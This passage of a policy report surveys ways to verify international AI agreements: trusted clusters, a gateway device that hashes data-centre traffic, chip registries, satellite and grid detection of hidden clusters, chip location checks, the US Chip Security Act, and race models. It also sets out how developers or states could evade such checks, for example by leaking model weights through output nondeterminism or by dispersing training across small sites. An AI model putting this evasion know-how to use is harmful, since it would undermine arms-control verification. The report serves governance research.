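Taps and sensors produce evidence that someone has to check against the developer's secret data. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides secure. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The developer controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals, checks that nobody leaves with a storage device, and limits what comes out to a few facts, such as whether the developer has complied. Inside, the verifier can repeat random segments of a declared training run, as in Shavit's proposal, and run its own safety tests on the model. A developer might still construct a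 false training record that passes, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such records among the unsolved problems.

### The Secure Gateway Device

A trusted cluster is much more useful if the verifier already holds a record that the developer cannot rewrite. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a Secure Gateway Device to create such a record at the boundary of a data centre. Every link between the AI chips and the outside world would pass through the device, which would compute hashes of all data going in or out and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later pick some hashes at random and require the developer to send the original data to a trusted cluster. The cluster would rerun the model on the recorded inputs and check that the outputs gave the same hashes. If 0.1% of the developer's records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least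 one of them.

The design contains no processor that both sides have to trust. The verifier's processor computes the hashes, and a passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the developer a copy of everything that processor sends. The developer can then confirm that only correct hashes leave the building. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

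Hashing would not stop a developer from hiding information in the format or timing of its traffic. The device therefore overwrites the parts of each message that a sender can normally choose and releases traffic on a fixed schedule.

All of this assumes that data can leave the data centre only through the device. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to make sure that the building has no secret cable or transmitter. The developer must also keep a copy of everything the device hashes, which they estimate at up to 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips of the H100's generation answering users at full speed. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

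The device makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it doesn't prevent the work itself. One large leak also remains. A model can give slightly different answers when it runs twice on the same input, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips fully occupied in answering users, 40 megabits a second could escape, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. The remedy is to make models give exactly repeatable answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published software for this in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

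Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably the smaller worry, because engineers have already built hardware that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of comparable devices to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Nobody knows how well the combination would withstand attack by a determined state, because there is no device to test yet.

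### What the published schemes cover

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features on the chip, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to perform all four tasks by itself, so that verification does not depend on any single method. They expect cheats to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three need little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

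Harack and colleagues published *Verification for International AI Governance* in the same month. Koopmanschap and Barten compared it with Baker and colleagues' scheme in their survey of eight proposals. Harack and colleagues include inspections of chip factories and monitoring of electricity use, which Baker and colleagues leave out, but not the other scheme's rerunning of declared work or interception of communications. Neither proposes a specific limit on compute, although Baker and colleagues cover only activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months.

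Koopmanschap and Barten ask how low a size limit can go before each method stops working. They split the problem into controlling known chips, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. Known chips stay manageable however low the limit, because inspectors who cannot establish what a data centre is doing can switch it off as a last resort. New chips are manageable for now, because only a handful of factories could make them and governments could halt production. Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the limit falls. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and assumes that each government enforces the rules at home. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

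### Following new chips from the factory

Keeping track of a chip is easier than finding it after it goes missing. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register five things: flexHEG devices, other AI chips, data centres, chip factories, and the machines that make chips. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen entries on each list. At data centres they would look for unregistered clusters, and at factories for production lines making undeclared chips. The registry would also show who is responsible for a missing chip. An agreement could work without a registry only if its devices were impossible to tamper with and blocked every violation, and if no one could misuse ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions are very unlikely to be met when states first rely on flexHEGs.

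The factories need supervision too, because a saboteur could alter the devices before they are sealed. Aarne and Petrie propose locking some production machines to the approved design, installing cameras, and keeping a representative of each bloc on site. An organisation other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. The overseers would assign finished devices to customers at random, so that anyone who corrupted a batch could not count on buying it. Experts would also examine a small random sample, perhaps 1 device in 1,000, in much greater detail.

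The value of this last check depends on how many devices the saboteur has altered. Each altered device has a 0.999 chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all *n* are left out is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance of examining at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 10% for 100 altered devices, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Aarne and Petrie also get 63% for 1,000 devices, but their footnote mislabels the formula as the probability that the sample contains no altered devices.

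A sample of 1 in 1,000 chips is likely to include an altered one if the cheating is large-scale. If someone had altered all of the roughly 3,800 chips in Shavit's example of a forbidden run, the sample would include at least one of them 98% of the time. But Aarne and Petrie point out that getting a powerful model out of the protected system may take only one altered device, which the sample would miss 999 times in 1,000.

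The calculation also assumes that the experts recognise every altered device they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 falls from 63% to 39%. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by taking detailed images of only some of the sampled chips. This would further reduce the chance of catching alterations that show up only in the images.

### Chips already in use

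Factory controls come too late for chips that companies have already bought. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from Epoch AI data that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Unidentified Chinese owners hold another 1.12 million, and a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers holds the remaining 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Fewer chips have a known location than a known owner. Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold only 15% of the stock, although it looked only for large ones.

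Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census based on chipmakers' sales records and then fit some of the older chips with flexHEGs. They expect the census to find most chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own them. Proving that a government has no secret data centre would be much harder, since the government may be able to influence the companies that keep the records.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a timetable for finding existing clusters, starting with the largest. For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls just before a cluster could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft treaty's limit.

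**Table 4. Finding clusters of different sizes**

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Draft treaty's deadline | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Very large buildings, substations and waste heat |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Cooling towers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
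| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Steady power use of about 26 kilowatts |

The timetable is too slow for the largest clusters. A site with 100,000 chips could break the limit within three hours after the treaty takes effect, so governments would have to know about it beforehand. The draft treaty expects governments to start tracking every cluster of more than 1,000 chips before they sign. The deadlines are targets, and no country has tried to meet them.

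### Satellites, informants and spies

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly by satellite. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is rare on small buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. In one test, software for detecting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure is based mainly on that test. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

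*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that visual and infrared satellite monitoring could be ready in less than a year. It warns, however, that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and may confuse data centres with other industrial buildings. Identifying an AI data centre therefore still requires someone to inspect the building from inside.

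All of these estimates are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried seriously could hide a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents and possibly, with difficulty, one of 100,000. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground or disguised site on land, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs.

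A data centre that is hidden from above still needs researchers, technicians, builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, companies that look like fronts, and factories that may have been converted. The International Atomic Energy Agency has investigated undeclared nuclear sites that national intelligence agencies first identified. For checks between states, the draft treaty rates whistleblowers and supply-chain records as very useful for clusters of every size down to 16 chips, but interviews as only somewhat useful. These ratings are based on judgement rather than experiments.

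### Many small sites

A developer could also spread training over many small sites instead of building a large one. Within a single country, electricity records can reveal far smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall estimates that 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use as much electricity on average as 16 H100s and their cooling. But most of them use much less at night, while an AI site runs around the clock. Among 796 buildings with average loads above 50 kilowatts, only six had similarly steady electricity use.

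A power company has carried out a similar search before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at 4,000 sites, by Parshall's estimate, and each site used about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The power company, BC Hydro, compared the electricity it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80%.

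A site that shares a meter with a larger business would not stand out in this way. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States that could hide 16 chips, so inspectors would have to visit them at random. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations over two years would take 131 such sites, and 2,649 visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need only 13 sites, and the same chance of finding one would take 24,112 visits a year. The US workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large government could manage either number. Both figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. In Parshall's worst case for the inspectors, they rise to 6,748 and 39,966.

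Parshall's results also weaken an earlier reason for optimism. Rahman calculated that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need 4,706 small sites. Parshall modified Rahman's simulator, allowed two years for the run, and needed only 298 sites that complied with the draft treaty's limit on memory. At the draft treaty's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost around $150 million, a small fraction of Rahman's estimate. One or two technicians might be enough to maintain a network of 130 sites, though electricians and landlords could also notice something odd. Rahman's and Parshall's estimates are both uncertain, since nobody knows how much efficiency a frontier-scale run would lose by being so dispersed. But if Parshall's is closer to the truth, a hidden run would involve far fewer people who might expose it than Rahman's figures suggested, and detection would depend more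 on inspections.

Parshall's method works only where inspectors can trust the meters, so it suits a government searching its own territory. A government that was cheating could falsify the records or generate the electricity separately. Inspectors can observe a country by satellite without its permission, but they can get electricity records only if its power companies cooperate. Between rival states, the evidence is therefore weakest for small sites, unless the agreement gives foreign inspectors access to the grid and the right to visit buildings.

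### When the same ability needs less compute

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations each year, so the clusters they need keep getting smaller. Parshall gives the current rate of improvement as a factor of three a year. If it continued, a model that now needs a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 1,100 in two years. Satellites can usually find the larger cluster but would usually miss the smaller one. Rahman assumes that a treaty restricting AI research would slow the improvement to 50% a year, in which case the same reduction would take more than five years. Better chips also make clusters harder to find, because they fit more computing power into a smaller building with a smaller electricity supply.

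The draft treaty aims to keep everyone's AI below a fixed level of ability, so it has to restrict algorithm research as well as chip use. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can maintain such a limit indefinitely. They would use verification to make sure that governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread, and would consider limiting chip production if governments needed more time. Aarne and Petrie are less worried. They argue that better algorithms usually help large developers too, so those with the most compute will stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defence. On this view, an agreement only has to cover the most advanced models of the day. That is reasonable if the main fear is that a rival will take the lead, but less so if a model of a certain ability would be dangerous in anyone's hands and no defence is ready.

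A hidden cluster also matters more to a rival if the agreement limits what everyone else can train. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would add between 6% and 16% to the capacity Epoch AI estimates for any one of the five leading developers, which is unlikely to decide an unrestricted race. But if both sides had agreed not to train any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same cluster could train a model with ten times that many in about four months, at the speeds the draft treaty assumes.

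## What has been built, and what do governments require so far?

A few of the mechanisms described so far are on sale, some exist as prototypes, and the most ambitious are still designs. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms, including administrative ones such as export controls, on a four-point scale. The scale condenses the nine "technology readiness levels" that engineers use to track an invention from first idea to routine operation.

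**Table 5. How close 20 mechanisms are to use**

| Level | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | 8 | Export controls, on-site inspection, cloud companies' billing records |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | 7 | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
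| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | 8 | On-chip metering, flexHEGs, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | 3 | Several governments jointly approving each training run |

The numbers add up to 26 because six mechanisms appear at two levels. Compute licensing, for example, is deployable if developers report their own figures, but needs research if the chips must enforce the limit.

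Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of a treaty: on-chip metering, proof that a particular training run produced a particular model, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), hardware off-switches, on-site inspection, and controls on the chip supply chain. Inspections could start now and supply-chain controls could be ready in the near term, but the other four require R&D. A domestic regulator has a much easier task, because billing records, identity checks and the power to suspend a customer's account are enough to enforce most reporting and licensing rules.

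These ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have got further in secret. If the ratings are roughly right, there is little time to develop and deploy on-chip mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and four more years to deploy them widely. Counting from April 2026, wide deployment would come between autumn 2031 and spring 2034. Governments can impose a new chip design only while a few firms make all the advanced chips. That leverage erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and lasts until about 2036 in the optimistic one.

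### On sale, in the laboratory and on paper

The security hardware on sale today was built for purposes other than verifying AI development. Nvidia's H100, for example, has cryptographic keys fused into it at the factory, checks its firmware when it starts, and can attest to what it is running. Nvidia added these features to protect companies using the same cloud from one another, and they do little against an owner who physically attacks the chip.

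Cloud companies already hold useful evidence, since they bill by the chip-hour and know how a customer's chips are connected. Software for classifying workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But as Ansari points out, nobody has systematically tested such software against a customer who is trying to disguise the work.

Prototypes include the certified safety test that Schnabl and colleagues ran on a small model, and checks on a chip's location. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative US think tank the Heritage Foundation, mentions demonstrations of location checks on H100s.

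Most of what a treaty would need has been designed but not built. One off-switch design, by James Petrie, would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block would control some of the chip's essential circuitry and halt it when the owner's licence expired. At roughly 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add defences against attackers who disturb a block's voltage or work out its secrets from its power use. Nobody has manufactured either this design or a flexHEG, so researchers cannot yet test the hardware by attacking it in a laboratory.

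### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Location verification is the on-chip mechanism closest to deployment. It times a chip's reply to a server at a known place. The server sends a random number for the chip to sign, so the owner cannot prepare the answer in advance.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so a chip that replies in *t* milliseconds is at most 150*t* km away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km, so it is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

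If a reply took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the server, because a congested network delays a signal just as distance does. The check can therefore show that a chip is near the server, but not that it is far away. A chip that someone has switched off or disconnected sends no reply, and a regulator then has to find out why.

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, judged the method much less precise than GPS but harder to deceive, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. Ansari cites an estimate that it would need only a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million in total over several years.

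A smuggler who extracted the private key of a chip in Shenzhen could use it on an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer location checks in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but a regulator would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, which is much harder.

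### How many chips go missing

The US is interested in location checks because chips are being smuggled to China in breach of its export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI compute in China and slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the time. Indictments and press investigations already account for nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range would be right only if investigators had found almost all the smuggled chips.

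C4ADS, a US research group that investigates illicit trade, traced some of the smuggling routes in *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026). The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

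*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed which methods of locating chips would help. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), which also cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This estimate is not directly comparable to Epoch AI's, which measures computing power rather than the number of chips.

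The CSET study compared five kinds of method: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and timing its replies. To be useful, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and timed replies met all four criteria, and the others all fell short on security.

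The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. This is strong evidence that timed replies are more cost-effective, if the model's assumptions are sound, but it doesn't show how much smuggling either method would prevent. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timed replies have serious limitations and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter. Their main value would be to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. Inspectors would still need to follow up on the leads.

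### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the US House. It would make the Department of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sold abroad. The 2025 text defined this as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism, which covers almost any safeguard.

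In August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that officials were discussing changes to chips or their software that would make the chips easier to locate, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

The bill then stalled. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Lobby News's record of the bill lists the vote as 42 to 0.

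Rehman (2026), a campaigner with no legal training, quotes the committee's text in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, and compares it with the original. The new definition lists examples, including timed replies and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The Department of Commerce would decide which to require, and if it chose audits, chipmakers could comply without changing their chips. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an owner who expected the auditors could move chips before they came.

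The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". Companies would also have to tell the department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be or shows signs of tampering. The committee extended the deadlines for these requirements.

**Table 6. Deadlines in two versions of the Chip Security Act**

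| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Companies must report possible diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| The Department of Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| The department requires stronger mechanisms that it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

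If the March version became law in December 2026, exported chips would need a basic mechanism by December 2027, and a requirement for anything stronger might not come until December 2030. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require $12 million in government spending from 2026 to 2031, subject to approval by Congress.

The bill's supporters tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A version that Huizenga filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June kept the one-year deadline for a basic mechanism. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of bills to tighten chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

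The defence bill that negotiators released on 8 December included the Chip Security Act and two other measures on exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Techkoll's Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) said the next day that the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

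### What chipmakers say they can do

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

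This is one supporter's recollection of a conversation, but other evidence supports it. When Foster was first planning legislation, independent experts told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Two sources also told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks the location of its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

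In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that does some of this. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. In his written testimony for the December hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that Nvidia had deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling. The software is a weak safeguard against customers who smuggle chips themselves, unless Nvidia or the law makes it compulsory.

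The two positions are compatible. Companies already report which country a chip is in when its owner cooperates. But the association can fairly call it "untested" whether this reporting is reliable when the owner has physical access to the chip and wants to deceive the server, because the demonstrations so far have not included a determined attack.

According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. This would bring American law much closer to the offline licences that researchers have proposed, though its aim would be to stop smugglers.

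### Location, user and use

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they do with it. The Chip Security Act is mainly about location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objected in May 2025 that location doesn't show how a chip is used, since a chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

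At the December hearing, Senator Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). All of those chips could pass a location check.

Advocates of the bill present this limit as an advantage. The CAIS Action Fund, a US group that lobbies for AI safety, assures chip owners that software for timed replies would not reveal what models they are training or what computations they are running. That makes the requirement easier for owners to accept, but a rival would need this information before agreeing to slow down.

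Some laws concern use, but they rely on developers' own reports. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess serious risks and report incidents, among other duties. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain tests models before release by agreement with the companies. Ansari found that none of the three had set up an independent technical way to check the amount of compute a developer reports.

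The Act could still be of some use to a later agreement. Rehman notes that the committee's text would allow the Department of Commerce to record the location and user of every advanced chip that leaves the country. Such a record would be a starting point for the census of existing chips that Aarne and Petrie propose, but the text would not require the department to keep it.

Present laws therefore require, at most, hardware evidence of where a chip is, while the case for stable cooperation depends on proof of what it does. The Act also covers only chips that leave the United States, so Washington would gain some information about chips abroad, but Beijing would gain none about what American developers are doing at home. In the stag hunt of Table 2, a developer that learned all its rival's chips were in approved buildings would have almost no reason to think cooperation more likely, because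 the rival could still skip its safety tests there.

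## Why might AI developers race at the cost of safety?

In the prisoner's dilemma of Table 1, a developer skips its safety tests even when it knows its rival is doing them, whereas in the stag hunt of Table 2 it skips them only if it doubts that its rival will do them. Researchers who have modelled the AI race disagree about which of these games it resembles. Most of the disagreement is about whether a developer that raced alone would end up better off than if everyone had held back.

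### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that lowers its safety from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 0.2 to its score, which might put it ahead of a rival, but triples the chance of disaster if it wins.

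A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*. Capability usually decides the race when *µ* is large, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. When *µ* is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

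The result also depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that is above 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins. It sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, which is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes few precautions. Table 7 applies the formulas with *µ* = 2.

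**Table 7. Chance of disaster when *µ* is 2**

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster. Extra teams usually do, except when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to take risks with safety.

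Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that, in their model, complete ignorance about capability is always safest, and public knowledge is usually worse than private knowledge, except when enmity and *µ* are both low. The teams learn how capable their rivals are, not how careful they are, so the result counts against verification only insofar as verification reveals capability. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) that published a developer's total compute would reveal something about its capability, while one that certified only that the developer had run its safety tests would reveal much less.

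The model leaves out two possibilities that matter for an agreement. One is that a team stays out of the race. The other is that a government would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, which the model excludes by capping enmity at 1, the level at which the two outcomes are equally bad.

### When the prize outweighs the risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models a race between two countries that weigh the danger against the prize. In the model, exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk.

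The country that gets AGI first receives *F*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *S*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one still gets AGI first with probability *w*, less than one half. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from ½ to 1 − *w*, so on average it gains (½ − *w*)(*F* − *S*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c*, and has the structure of a stag hunt if it is smaller. Table 8 gives the payoffs for two values of *c* when *F* is 10, *S* is 2 and *w* is ¼, which makes the gain 2.

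**Table 8. One country's payoff in the RAND model**

| Outcome | Danger costs 1 | Danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 3 | 1 |

A player does best by accelerating alone if the danger lowers a player's payoff by 1 (Table 1), but does best when all players keep to the baseline if the danger lowers it by 3 (Table 2). So the same race can be either game, depending on how the players weigh the danger against the prize.

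Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both columns because once one country accelerates, both face the danger whether or not the second accelerates too. Holding back would only reduce the second country's chance of winning. This would change if acceleration by the second country made a catastrophe more likely, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave for later work.

They also assume that both countries see the harms and benefits in the same way. Suppose instead that one country rates the danger at 3 and the other rates it at 1. The less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried country foresees this and accelerates too. A HEM would not help them, because the less worried country does not intend to comply.

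Governments can change their pace over time. In the repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each one. Until it arrives, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Abraham and colleagues first suppose that each country keeps the same pace throughout. In the column of Table 8 where the harm from the danger is set at 1, a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round makes cooperation stable as long as the baseline pace earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the baseline pace has to earn at least 1 more, because there are fewer rounds in which to collect the ordinary returns.

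Cooperation is easier when countries can respond to each other, so a race that is a prisoner's dilemma when played once can support cooperation when played repeatedly. Under a "grim trigger", both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A country that cheats gets a head start for one round and then faces a full race. If ordinary returns are the same at either pace, a country does not benefit from cheating as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a single round is below the danger, *c*, divided by the gain from accelerating alone. With a danger of 1 and a gain of 2, that limit is 50%.

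The threat works only if the other country notices the breach. In effect, a round lasts as long as cheating stays hidden, so faster detection leaves less time for AGI to arrive before the other country responds. Verification could therefore help even in a prisoner's dilemma, by making a threat credible.

A second RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), modelled the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Its results for repeated play were more pessimistic than the first analysis's: repeating the game made the competition worse, as did the prospect of pre-emptive strikes or of "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs. Conditions for cooperation could emerge when Root added cumulative risks such as misuse and misaligned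 AI. In both analyses, cooperation becomes more likely when the technology itself threatens both sides.

### The case for a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is too dangerous to be a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, racing threatens the survival of the state that does it.

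The most immediate threat is war. If a nuclear power expected another state's AI to neutralise its deterrent, it would have reason to attack that state's data centres before the project was finished. The state building the AI could avoid this if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then the builder would have no reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be very hard at that scale. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

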